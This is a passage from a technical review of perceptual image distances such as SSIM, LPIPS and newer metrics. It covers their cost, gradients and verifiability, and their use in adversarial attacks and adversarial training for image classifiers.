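The exact ratios depend on the conversion to a common scale, which was fitted to the kinds of damage in TID2013 and may not hold for movement. But the human threshold for rotation is about 14 times that of LPIPS even at the lower end of its margin of error, so the conversion would have to be very wrong to explain the gap.

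### Distances that show their reasons

It is hard to tell from an LPIPS score which differences produced it, because each activation depends on many pixels in a complicated way. Two recent distances are designed so that people can inspect the result.

Seidler and colleagues' own distance, SUSS, begins with a network that looks at one image and predicts how its pixels would vary if someone altered it slightly. They trained the network on ImageNet photographs with small shifts, rotations, enlargements and colour changes, up to about the just noticeable level. It produces an expected image μ and a table of numbers L that describes which pixels tend to change together. For a second image Y, the main part of the score is

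−½ · ‖Lᵀ(Y − μ)‖².

The program subtracts the expected image from Y, then shrinks the kinds of difference that were common in training and enlarges the uncommon ones. It does this for brightness at three sizes and for colour, and adds the results using weights learned from people's judgements. The transformed differences keep the layout of an image, so a user can see which areas lowered the score.

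SUSS loses accuracy in exchange. In Seidler and colleagues' measurements on BAPPS, the basic version matched people's judgments 60.5% of the time, about as often as SSIM and less often than PSNR, although the paper describes SUSS as consistently better than both. Tuning SUSS on BAPPS raised the figure to 64.3%, compared with 68.7% for LPIPS in the same comparison. SUSS does better as a common scale for different kinds of distortion. In the consistency test where SSIM beat PSNR, SUSS beat LPIPS in six of the eight groups of distortions.

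SUSS is not symmetric. The network processes only one of the two images, so swapping them changes the score. This could help against an attacker. If the defender gives the network the original image, μ and L are fixed, and the score is a quadratic function of the altered image. The attacker can still look for changes that L shrinks too much, but can't manipulate the network's output, because the network never processes the altered image.

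*A new Image Similarity Metric for a Perceptual and Transparent Geometric and Chromatic Assessment* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) describes EDOKS, which compares the texture and colour of two images without a neural network. For texture, it divides a grey version of each image into blocks and measures how strongly each block responds to 24 striped filters, at four scales and six angles. It then groups similar blocks and compares the two images' mixes of textures by earth mover's distance. For colour, it averages the differences between corresponding pixels in Oklab, a coordinate system in which equal distances are meant to look equally large. EDOKS produces separate maps for texture and colour, so a user can tell a change in one from a change in the other.

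On the same-or-different pairs in BAPPS, EDOKS had a rank correlation of 0.537 with people's answers, compared with 0.365 for SSIM, 0.633 for LPIPS and 0.649 for DISTS. EDOKS did well for a method without learned features, which suggests that much of SSIM's shortfall comes from its crude description of texture and its neglect of colour. Movement is still a problem for EDOKS because its colour part, like CIEDE2000, compares images pixel by pixel.

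### Whose similarity, and in what respect?

None of these distances changes with the viewer or the viewer's task. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) tried to fit LPIPS more closely to a particular group of people and a particular task. Twenty participants each tried to reproduce ten target pictures by rewording their prompts to an image generator, with ten attempts per picture. They then ranked their attempts at each picture from most to least similar to the target.

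The researchers left AlexNet unchanged and retrained only the weights that LPIPS uses to combine its activations. For each pair of attempts, the training penalty was

max(0, d(target, better) − d(target, worse) + 0.03),

which is zero once the attempt that the person ranked higher is closer to the target by at least 0.03. The rank correlation with people's rankings rose from 0.432 to 0.524. The improvement shows that the standard weights are not the best for every task, but the paper's subtitle, *A Personalized Metric for AI-Generated Image Similarity*, promises more than this. Trinh and colleagues trained one set of weights for everybody, so the result reflects the group's average preferences. They also acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the new weights carry over to unseen images.

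TPIPS, a distance that Wang, Nitzan and colleagues released in July 2026, takes two images and a phrase such as "pose" or "background", and returns how similar the images are in that respect. To train it, they collected about a million votes on some 24,000 sets of three generated images. For each set, five people picked the odd one out in each of several respects, and the researchers dropped any respect for which at least three of the five couldn't tell which image it was.

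The training turns similarities between pairs into a prediction about the odd one out. If s₂₃ is the similarity between the second and third images, the predicted chance that people pick the first is

e^(s₂₃/τ) / (e^(s₂₃/τ) + e^(s₁₃/τ) + e^(s₁₂/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the prediction favours the largest similarity. The more alike the second and third images are in the stated respect, the more likely the first is to be the odd one out.

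TPIPS was trained from a large model that processes both images and text. It matched human judgments at a rate within 2.8 points of the 67.5% at which people agreed with one another. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4%. On the output of 17 image-processing programs that TPIPS was not trained on, it fell 10 points short of human agreement.

TPIPS doesn't always compare images in one respect while ignoring the others. When Wang and colleagues asked it to compare only the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. It also takes much more compute to run than LPIPS, and because it is a neural network, it is presumably vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

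The votes nevertheless expose a limit that no improvement to LPIPS or DreamSim can remove. Suppose the original picture shows a brown cow standing up, picture A shows a brown cow lying down, and picture B shows a white cow standing up. Asked about colour, people will say that A is closer to the original, and asked about pose, they will choose B. A single distance would have to satisfy both

d(original, A) < d(original, B) and d(original, B) < d(original, A),

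which is impossible. It can match one answer or a compromise between them. Wang and colleagues also asked about overall similarity, so a single distance can still aim to predict that judgement. But someone who uses it as a budget has then accepted a particular balance between colour, pose and everything else, usually without having chosen it.

This argument applies to pictures that look alike to some degree. It is much weaker for changes that nobody can detect, because a person who can't tell two images apart can't see a difference in colour, pose or any other respect. For a given viewer and given viewing conditions, a change is either detectable or not, and a single distance could in principle predict which. None of the distances tested so far does this reliably, as their results on small rotations show.

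## What each distance costs to compute, search with and verify

A distance measure must be practical to compute with as well as accurate. An attack or a counterfactual search may evaluate the distance thousands of times for one image, and a proof of robustness must show that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within the distance budget. SSIM, LPIPS and their gradients are practical to compute, but keeping a search within an SSIM or LPIPS budget is awkward, and proving robustness for every image within that budget is nearly impossible.

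### Computing the distance once

Squared error takes three operations per value, or nine per colour pixel. *An Entropy-based Model for a Fast Computation of SSIM* (Bruni and Vitulano, 2016) gives a count of (8w² + 18)N operations for SSIM, where N is the number of pixels and w is the window width. An 11-pixel window therefore needs 986 operations per pixel, and a colour image needs nearly three times as many per pixel.

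A program can avoid most of this work by averaging along the rows first and then down the columns, which the usual window weights allow. Each pass takes 11 multiplications and 10 additions per pixel. SSIM needs five such averages (of each image, of each image's squares and of the product of the two images), so they take 210 operations per pixel in total.

LPIPS takes much more computation because it runs a network. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the layers of AlexNet that LPIPS uses perform about 0.66 billion multiplications, or 13,000 per pixel, and about as many additions. LPIPS needs the network's results for both images, but a search can store those for the original and reuse them.

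The table gives published times for comparing one pair of images. The SSIM times come from the documentation of FastCUDASSIM.jl, a package that computes SSIM on graphics cards, and are medians for colour images. The other times are averages over 1,000 runs from *MILO* (2025), which introduces a small trained distance of the same name. PieAPP is a larger trained distance.

| Distance and program | Image size | Hardware | Time |
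|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM, ImageQualityIndexes.jl | 1920 × 1080 | Intel i7-7700K processor | 556 ms |
| SSIM, SSIMLoss.jl | 1920 × 1080 | RTX 3070 graphics card | 58.2 ms |
| SSIM, pytorch-msssim | 1920 × 1080 | RTX 3070 graphics card | 8.55 ms |
| SSIM, FastCUDASSIM.jl | 1920 × 1080 | RTX 3070 graphics card | 0.81 ms |
| MILO | 512 × 384 | Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card | 3.94 ms |
| LPIPS | 512 × 384 | Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card | 18.97 ms |
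| PieAPP | 512 × 384 | Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card | 72.75 ms |

Software affects speed as much as the formula does. On the same graphics card, the fastest program in the table computes SSIM about 70 times as fast as the slowest, mainly because it rarely reads from the card's main memory. LPIPS took over 20 times as long as the fastest SSIM program, on an image with about a tenth of the pixels. The comparison between LPIPS and SSIM is rough, because the cards differ and small images may not use a card's full capacity.

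Neither distance adds much computation to an attack, which already has to run the classifier at every step. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, needs about 4 billion multiplications per photograph, so LPIPS with AlexNet adds roughly a sixth to that. The difference in computation would be more noticeable to someone comparing millions of image pairs without running a classifier.

The normalised Laplacian pyramid distance (NLPD), which is included in plenoptic, also improves on SSIM without a large network. It subtracts a blurred copy from each image at several sizes, divides the remainder by the local contrast and compares the results by squared error. In the tutorial's test on TID2013, NLPD followed people's ratings more closely than MS-SSIM did.

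### Estimating SSIM from fifty blocks

*An entropy based approach for SSIM speed up* (Bruni and Vitulano, 2017) reports computing SSIM about 200 times faster, with a relative error often below 5%. The idea is that people judge a picture's quality from the few places where their eyes rest, so a program may be able to do the same. Huang and colleagues pointed to this paper in their survey, where they hoped that faster methods would make SSIM more practical.

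The 2016 paper describes one such procedure. The program divides a coarse copy of the image into eight regions by brightness. It picks a point at random, computes SSIM on a block of 17 by 17 pixels around it, then picks the next point from a region chosen with probabilities that depend on the regions' sizes. After k blocks with scores M₁ to Mₖ, it calculates

H(M₁, …, Mₖ)/k + (k + 2 log₂ k + 1)/(2 · 17²),

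where H is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how much information they contain. The first term tends to fall as new blocks add less information, and the second is a charge for using more blocks. When the total rises, the program stops and averages the scores it has.

On a photograph of 512 by 384 pixels, the program used fewer than 50 blocks on average, whereas full SSIM uses 196,608 windows. Dividing the image and choosing the blocks also takes time, so the program reduces computation by a factor of about 200 rather than several thousand. Bruni and Vitulano report an error of at most 8%, but their results include a 9.0% error for the strongest high-frequency noise.

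These errors are proportionally larger when the program needs a distance and uses 1 − SSIM. For mild JPEG compression, the average error was 0.53% of an SSIM of 0.945, or about 0.005. That is about 9% of the distance, which is only 0.055.

The method is also unsuitable for many attacks, because Bruni and Vitulano designed it for distortions that affect the whole image. Fifty blocks cover at most 7% of the photograph, so an altered patch could easily fall outside them. The estimate has no gradient at pixels outside the chosen blocks. Graphics cards now compute full SSIM in under a millisecond, so the shortcut is less necessary than it was.

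### The gradient of SSIM

Huang and colleagues' other reservation about SSIM was whether its gradient has an analytical solution. It does, and the derivation is short. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two brackets in the numerator of the SSIM formula, and B₁ and B₂ the two in the denominator. If x is a window of the original, y is the same window of the altered image and wᵢ is the weight of pixel i, then

∂SSIM/∂yᵢ = 2wᵢ · SSIM · [μ₁/A₁ − μ₂/B₁ + (xᵢ − μ₁)/A₂ − (yᵢ − μ₂)/B₂].

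The constants keep B₁ and B₂ above zero. If A₂ is zero, multiplying SSIM into the bracket first removes the division by A₂. The gradient for the whole image is the average of the gradients over all windows, and windows that don't contain the pixel contribute zero.

Nobody has to program this formula by hand. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) uses a small network with one convolutional layer to compute the means, variances and covariance, then obtains the gradient by back-propagation, the standard method for training networks. Current libraries compute the gradient automatically. PIQ is a collection of image quality measures, and its documentation page *Class Interface* shows a single command that does this for a variant of SSIM.

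The gradient is also fast to compute. In the FastCUDASSIM.jl benchmark, SSIM and its gradient together took 1.70 ms for a batch of 32 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. This is about twice the time SSIM alone took for one 1920 by 1080 image, which has about as many pixels as the whole batch.

The rest of the objection is about the shape of SSIM. In a convex problem, every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted, and a search that keeps going downhill reaches the best answer. The classifier already makes the problem non-convex, but Hameed and György (2021) found in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* that SSIM's lack of concavity still makes the search hard in practice, so they split SSIM into its brightness term and its combined contrast and structure term and set a separate limit for each.

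The split helps because each limit defines a simple shape when there is only one window. With equal weights, the patterns whose contrast and structure term is at least ζ form a round ball, centred on the original pattern with its contrast multiplied by 1/ζ. But full SSIM averages over thousands of overlapping windows, and a limit on that average need not define a simple shape. Hameed and György's method ran 1,000 steps for each of nine settings of the weight on the classifier's loss, and they acknowledge that it may not find a solution.

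*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) puts part of the difficulty down to SSIM's violation of the triangle inequality. That can't be the whole explanation, because squared L2 distance violates the inequality too and is convex. The paper's remedy is useful all the same. If S₁ and S₂ are the two terms, then

1 − SSIM = (1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂),

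and the last product is negligible for small changes. With S₁ = 0.98 and S₂ = 0.97, the exact distance is 0.0494 and the sum of the first two parts is 0.05. A search can therefore use the simpler sum.

The bracket in the gradient formula is zero at the original image, so SSIM's gradient doesn't indicate which changes are least visible at the first step of a search. LPIPS's gradient is also zero there because LPIPS adds squared differences. The second derivatives contain this information, since they describe how quickly the distance grows in each direction.

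### The steepest step under each distance

A small perturbation v raises the classifier's loss by about g · v = g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the size of v is limited to ε, the v that maximizes this sum changes only the value with the steepest gradient under L1, is proportional to the gradient under L2, and changes every value by ε under L-infinity.

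For a perceptual distance, the growth of the distance near the original is approximately

d(x, x + v) ≈ vᵀMv,

where M is a matrix with one row and one column per pixel value. For LPIPS, it comes from how much each pixel value changes each normalised activation. The attacker maximises g · v with vᵀMv = ε². At the best step, g must be parallel to the gradient of the limit, 2Mv, since otherwise a small move along the limit would still increase the loss. It follows that v is proportional to M⁻¹g.

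The table applies each rule to a two-value image, with a gradient of (3, 4) and a limit of 1. In the last row, M has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a change to the first value counts nine times as much as the same change to the second. The first value might be in clear sky and the second in foliage.

| Limit | Best step | Step for g = (3, 4) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
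| L1 | ε · sign(gⱼ) at the largest \|gⱼ\| | (0, 1) | 4 |
| L2 | εg / ‖g‖₂ | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| L-infinity | ε · sign(g) | (1, 1) | 7 |
| Local perceptual | εM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g) | (0.08, 0.97) | 4.12 |

The perceptual step puts nearly all the change in the foliage, even though the two gradients are similar.

Computing this step is harder for a real image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so M has about 22.7 billion entries and would take about 90 gigabytes to store. The conjugate gradient method approximates M⁻¹g without storing M. It uses only products of M with a vector, each of which takes roughly as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the distance's network. The formula also fails if the distance ignores some change, because M then has no inverse. Adding a small constant to M's diagonal fixes this, but makes the distance depend slightly on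 the L2 norm.

### Returning to the budget

When a perturbation v exceeds the budget ε, projected gradient descent moves it to the nearest permitted perturbation. For L-infinity, it clips each value to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it multiplies v by ε/‖v‖₂. With a budget of 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.25, 0.25) under L-infinity and (0.15, 0.2) under L2. Both operations are exact and take a few calculations per value.

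SSIM and LPIPS have no such formula. Finding the nearest image with an LPIPS distance of at most ε is itself an optimisation problem, and if the permitted set is not convex, there may be several nearest images. A simpler method is to shrink the perturbation towards zero until the distance is small enough. Halving the interval ten times locates a suitable scale to about one part in a thousand and requires ten distance evaluations. The result is within the limit but is usually not the nearest permitted image, so the search may lose some of its progress.

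Penalty methods, such as Carlini and Wagner's attack, avoid projection by adding the distance to the loss, but they require choosing a weight for it. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and classifiers. Such attacks therefore repeat the whole search with different weights.

### Augmented Lagrangian attacks

Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA, adjusts the weight during a single search. It minimises the distance D(x′, x) while requiring h < 0, where h is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This ratio is negative only when the classifier is wrong, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it.

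At each step the program reduces D(x′, x) + P(h), where P is a penalty with an adjustable weight μ. It then moves μ towards the slope of P at the current h. When both of the penalty's settings are at their starting value of 1, the slope is 2.125 at h = 0.5 and 0.44 at h = −0.5. The penalty therefore gets more weight while the attack is failing and less once it has succeeded, which leaves more room to reduce the distance.

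The standard augmented Lagrangian method nearly finishes a search before it updates the weight. Rony and colleagues update the image and the weight at every step, which is faster but makes the weight jump. They smooth the weight by keeping 90% of its old value at each update in searches of 1,000 steps, and 50% in searches of 100. In one example with a handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the final L2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71.

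Little else changes from one distance to another. The user sets the size of the first step, measured in the chosen distance, for example 0.1 for L2, 0.001 for LPIPS and 0.00003 for 1 − SSIM.

The table shows LPIPS results averaged over three classifiers for each image collection. LPA is an earlier attack that works within a fixed LPIPS budget. Rony and colleagues ran it repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which it worked. Passes are classifier runs per image, each with about one backward pass.

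| Attack | CIFAR-10, median LPIPS | CIFAR-10, passes | ImageNet, median LPIPS | ImageNet, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 0.0047 | 6,658 | 0.0207 | 4,950 |
| LPA | 0.0539 | 1,118 | 0.0579 | 1,211 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.0247 | 100 | 0.0159 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.0060 | 1,000 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |

All four attacks succeeded on every image, except that the 100-step version of ALMA succeeded on 99.97% of CIFAR-10 images. None of the attacks had a maximum distance, so their success rates are of little use for comparing them, and the distances are more informative. On CIFAR-10 the penalty method found slightly closer images than ALMA, but it needed over six times as many passes.

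ALMA also succeeded on every image with SSIM, at both 100 and 1,000 steps. The longer search reduced the median 1 − SSIM for an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 0.0000044 to 0.0000005.

Rony and colleagues report passes instead of seconds so that the results don't depend on the hardware. They reason that the rest of an attack usually takes negligible time. This is true of computing a norm but less so of computing LPIPS, which runs its own network.

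A general method can also perform worse than a specialised one. Under L1 on ImageNet, ALMA's median distance after 1,000 steps was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN, an attack designed for norms. However, FMN failed on about 6% of images. Under L2, the two methods' median distances were almost equal.

Huang and colleagues claimed in their survey that most techniques do not depend on the choice of distance, provided it is efficient to compute. This looks about right for searches that need only a gradient. *DASH* (2025), an attack that uses SSIM as its constraint, reports similar results with LPIPS. The claim does not hold for attacks that rely on projection, and is least true of verification.

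### Proving a property for every image in the ball

An attack that fails does not prove that a classifier is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A verifier tries to prove that no image in the epsilon-ball changes the label. The L-infinity ball suits this task because it gives each pixel its own interval:

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

The verifier can pass these intervals through the network one layer at a time. Take an image with two values, 0.5 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The intervals are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. Suppose the network computes

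a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5,

and keeps its label as long as b − a is positive. The verifier finds that a is in [0, 0.3] and b in [0.2, 0.6], so b − a is in [−0.1, 0.6]. It can't rule out a change of label.

In fact the label never changes within this budget, because the true range of b − a is [0.1, 0.5]. The verifier combined the smallest b with the largest a, although no single image produces both. With a budget of 0.05, the same calculation gives [0.1, 0.5] and the proof succeeds.

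This kind of slack can build up at each of a real network's many layers. In 2020, Huang and colleagues described a choice between exact methods, which could not handle state-of-the-art networks, and approximate ones, which could not give tight bounds.

An L2 ball is harder to describe with intervals, but its effect on the first layer is still easy to bound. If a unit computes the weighted sum w · x′, a perturbation of size at most ε is guaranteed to change the sum by at most ε‖w‖₂ for L2 and ε‖w‖₁ for L-infinity. The matching formula for a perceptual distance relies on the approximation vᵀMv, which may be wrong further from the original image, so it cannot be used in a proof.

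Replacing an SSIM ball with an interval for each pixel does not work. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has 45,796 positions for an 11-pixel window, and each pixel appears in at most 121 of them. Even if the scores of all 121 windows fell from 1 to −1, the average would drop by only 0.0053, so a budget of 1 − SSIM ≤ 0.01 lets any one pixel take any value. Every pixel's interval is therefore [0, 1], and the verifier would have to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every possible image.

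With LPIPS, the verifier has to handle two networks, the classifier and the one that computes the distance. The distance budget constrains normalised and squared activations, so the set of permitted images has no simple description in terms of pixels. A distance with a Lipschitz guarantee, such as LipSim, doesn't solve this. The guarantee implies that a small L2 ball lies inside the perceptual ball, but a proof would need a simple set that contains the whole perceptual ball.

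### Smaller sets that a verifier can handle

A verifier can cover one kind of change that has only a few parameters, rather than every image that looks similar. A rotation, for example, depends on a single angle, so the verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals and bound each pixel's value over each interval.

If the program blends neighbouring pixels, shifting the one-pixel stripes sideways by t pixels turns a black pixel into the grey value t and a white one into 1 − t. For shifts from 0 to 1, every pixel's interval is [0, 1], which excludes no grey value. For shifts from 0 to 0.1, the interval is [0, 0.1] for black pixels and [0.9, 1] for white ones. Keeping the formulas t and 1 − t is better still than using separate intervals, because it preserves the fact that the two values add up to 1.

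The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of settings. Covering rotations of up to 30 degrees either way in steps of 0.1 degrees takes 600 pieces. Adding shifts of up to 3 pixels along both axes, in steps of 0.1 pixels, multiplies this by 3,600, to 2.16 million pieces for one image.

Changes such as different lighting have no simple formula, but a network can learn them from pairs of images. After training, a generator G takes the original image and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered image. The permitted set is then

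{G(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ r},

which is an ordinary L2 ball in z, with perhaps a hundred dimensions instead of 150,528. The verifier still has to pass that ball through both the generator and the classifier.

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

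σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 1.16. The proof treats the network as a closed box, so the network's size affects only the time each run takes. The program has to estimate p from many runs per image, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

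The same method works if the noise is added to z, the generator's input. The guarantee then covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to render a shadow from the left, even a proof for the whole ball does not cover images with that shadow, however natural they would look to a person.

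## Adversarial examples and defences under perceptual distances

Adversarial training puts a distance inside the classifier's training objective. At each step, a program searches the epsilon-ball around a training image for the version that the classifier gets most wrong, then adjusts the classifier to give that version the original label. If θ stands for the classifier's adjustable weights, f for its output and y for the correct label, training tries to

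minimise over θ: the average of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y) ].

The ball is the defender's threat model, the set of changes the defender assumes an attacker can make. Every image in the ball gets the same label y, so a poor choice of D can spoil a defence.

### Changes left out and changes let in

The ball of allowed perturbations may leave out changes that people would not notice. If it does, the defender trains and tests on only some of the images that matter, and the reported accuracy is too high. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier against L-infinity attacks on ImageNet-100. It correctly classified 55.7% of the test photographs under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 4/255, but only 3.7% under an L2 attack. People noticed the two kinds of change at similar rates, in 11% and 12% of cases.

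The L2 attack could move some values by more than 4 steps, and the classifier's training had not included changes that large. The attack did not need a larger total change. Its L2 budget was 1,200 on the 0 to 255 scale, while moving every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 4 steps gives an L2 norm of about 1,550.

The ball may also include changes that alter what people see. Hameed and György attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers with projected gradient descent, raising the L-infinity budget step by step. The accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier fell from 47% at 8/255 to 9% at 20/255. But they found that some of the aeroplanes and deer now looked like a frog, a dog or a bird. Counting the new labels on those images as mistakes makes the classifier look worse than it is.

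Training on such pictures does more harm, because it rewards the classifier for answering "aeroplane" when shown a frog. Another classifier in the same test, trained by a method called feature scattering, kept an accuracy of 47% to 62% at 20/255, depending on the attack's loss function. Hameed and György observe that it also kept more of the old labels on the pictures that had changed category, where a higher score means more mistakes. In the extreme case, an L-infinity budget of 0.5, every ball contains the same uniform grey image, so the classifier is trained to give that image every label at once.

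No pixel-norm budget seems to avoid both errors, so researchers hope that a perceptual distance will give a ball with a better shape.

### Attacks guided by SSIM

Hameed and György replaced the norm with SSIM and attacked adversarially trained classifiers. The first was trained to recognise handwritten digits under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3. Attacks of that kind succeeded on only 7% of test digits, but the SSIM attack succeeded on nearly all.

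So did the elastic net attack, which penalises a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms. The two attacks differed mainly in their worst images. Some of the elastic net digits were unreadable, whereas the new attack's images all had an SSIM above 0.5. In one example, the elastic net attack almost erased a 3, with an L2 norm of 2.69 and an SSIM of 0.39. A version of the SSIM attack that started from this result reached an L2 norm of 2.67 and an SSIM of 0.58, and its digit was plainly a 3. The L1 and L-infinity norms of the two changes were also nearly equal.

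On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György attacked three defences with 1,000 images: standard adversarial training, a variant of it that needs less compute, and feature scattering. With no lower limit on SSIM, the SSIM attack fooled all three on every image. An attack with no limit should always succeed eventually, so comparing attacks at a fixed SSIM is more useful. Against feature scattering, the SSIM attack's success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's when images needed an SSIM of at least 0.8, and about 20 points higher at 0.9.

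The attack optimised SSIM and was also evaluated by it, so some advantage over an attack that optimised norms was almost guaranteed. Even so, the advantage was not consistent on the digits. When an SSIM above 0.8 was required, the elastic net attack did slightly better than the SSIM attack that started from the unaltered image. Only the researchers compared the images by eye, and they concede that some changes remain visible even at an SSIM of 0.95 or more. The failure of the defences is stronger evidence than the image-quality scores. The two adversarially trained classifiers had held up reasonably well against perturbations of up to 8/255, but larger perturbations fooled them while leaving the object recognisable.

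Some of the gain does not require a new attack. Projected gradient descent usually returns the image from its last step, even if an earlier image already fooled the classifier with less distortion. Returning the successful image with the highest SSIM instead raised the success rate by about 6% to 11% when the required SSIM was 0.8.

### Attacks guided by LPIPS

In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) also replaced the L2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack, using LPIPS computed with VGG, an older image classifier. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled four ordinary classifiers every time. The perturbations were larger than those of the L2 attack and looked more like changes in lighting or contrast than like static.

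They also ran versions guided by squared error and by SSIM, which fooled the classifiers just as often. In their examples, the SSIM version left noise along the four edges of the image. A likely reason is that a pixel in the middle of an image belongs to 121 SSIM windows and a corner pixel to only one, if the program uses only windows that fit inside the image. Noise at the border then adds very little to the SSIM distance, so a search that minimises this distance will put noise there.

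Wang and colleagues tested two simple defences, which clean up an image before the classifier receives it. One resaves the image as a JPEG, and the other reduces each colour value to 4 bits. The table shows how often each attack still fooled the classifier.

| Classifier | JPEG, L2 attack | JPEG, LPIPS attack | 4 digits, L2 attack | 4 digits, LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 85.1% | 81.5% | 84.7% |
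| VGG-19 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.6% | 85.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.4% | 83.5% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 76.0% | 76.7% | 84.6% | 79.3% |

Both defences had already failed against the L2 attack. LPIPS added three or four points in five of the eight cases, made little or no difference in two, and lost five points in one. None of the targets was adversarially trained, so these results don't show how well an LPIPS attack works against a serious defence.

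The change of distance mattered more for transfer, where the attacker makes an image with one classifier and uses it against another. Adding LPIPS to a transfer attack called MI-FGSM raised its success rate by 10% to 30% on average. Up to 90% of the resulting images also made object detectors mislabel or miss an object. Larger perturbations tend to transfer better, so part of this gain may come from using a distance that permits more change. It is unknown whether people would notice the changes, because Wang and colleagues judged invisibility from their own example images and did not show them to independent viewers.

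### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues went further than either attack by using LPIPS to define which perturbations a defence should withstand, training classifiers against them, and asking people about the images.

The *perceptual threat model* is an ideal defined by the true perceptual distance d* and the threshold ε* below which people can't tell two images apart. For an image x, it contains every misclassified image x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. It covers only changes people can't detect, so it excludes a bright sticker on a stop sign, even though people would still read the sign correctly.

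Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues put LPIPS in its place and call the result the *neural perceptual threat model*. An image x′ belongs to it if

C(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where C is the classifier's label and φ(x) is one long list of the network's normalised activations for x, scaled so that large layers don't outweigh small ones. This is LPIPS without the learned channel weights and with a square root over the whole sum. The root makes the distance obey the triangle inequality. It also changes the scale, so a budget of 0.5 here corresponds to 0.25 in the usual formula with equal weights.

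The network that computes φ can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier under attack. The paper uses both, and calls the first externally bounded and the second self-bounded.

To find images in this set, the team adapted projected gradient descent to LPIPS, using approximations for the step and the projection, and also built the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which Rony and colleagues later used as a baseline. LPA maximises

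margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where the margin is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. The search starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten, up to four times, whenever the result falls outside. A final projection brings back any image that is still too far away.

### Training with LPIPS

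Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the objective at the start of this section with LPIPS as D. Running the full LPA for every training image would take too long, so PAT uses a faster version that raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single search of ten steps. This version skips the projection, so some training images lie outside the stated budget.

In the self-bounded version, the distance changes as the classifier learns. It starts from random features, but even an untrained network's features agreed with people's answers better than L2 did.

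The team also attacked only the training images the classifier already labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 74.5% to 82.4%, but lowered the share of images on which the classifier withstood all four other attacks from 26.8% to 21.9%.

### How visible the attacks were

To set comparable budgets, Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the same-or-different test from the LPIPS experiments with photographs and their adversarial versions. Mechanical Turk workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. The workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is a rough floor for the figures below.

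The JPEG attack changes the numbers stored in a JPEG file rather than the pixel values. StAdv warps the image by moving pixels slightly. ReColorAdv shifts colours by the same rule across the whole image. The last column gives each attack's success at the medium budget against a classifier trained to resist that attack.

| Attack | Noticed, small budget | Noticed, medium | Noticed, large | Success, medium |
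|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% | 30.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 14% | 27% | 45% | 98.4% |

Each attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack. This is the best evidence for the threat model, but it doesn't show that LPIPS ranks individual images well, because the correlation is based on averages for whole attacks at budgets from small to large.

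The last two rows are less favourable. Both attacks had an LPIPS budget of 0.5 at the medium level, yet people noticed LPA three times as often as the other attack. At the small and medium budgets, they also noticed LPA about twice as often as the L2 or L-infinity attack. The paper calls LPA imperceptible at the medium budget, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 27%, compared with 4% for identical pairs. A strong search inside an LPIPS ball seems to find changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests.

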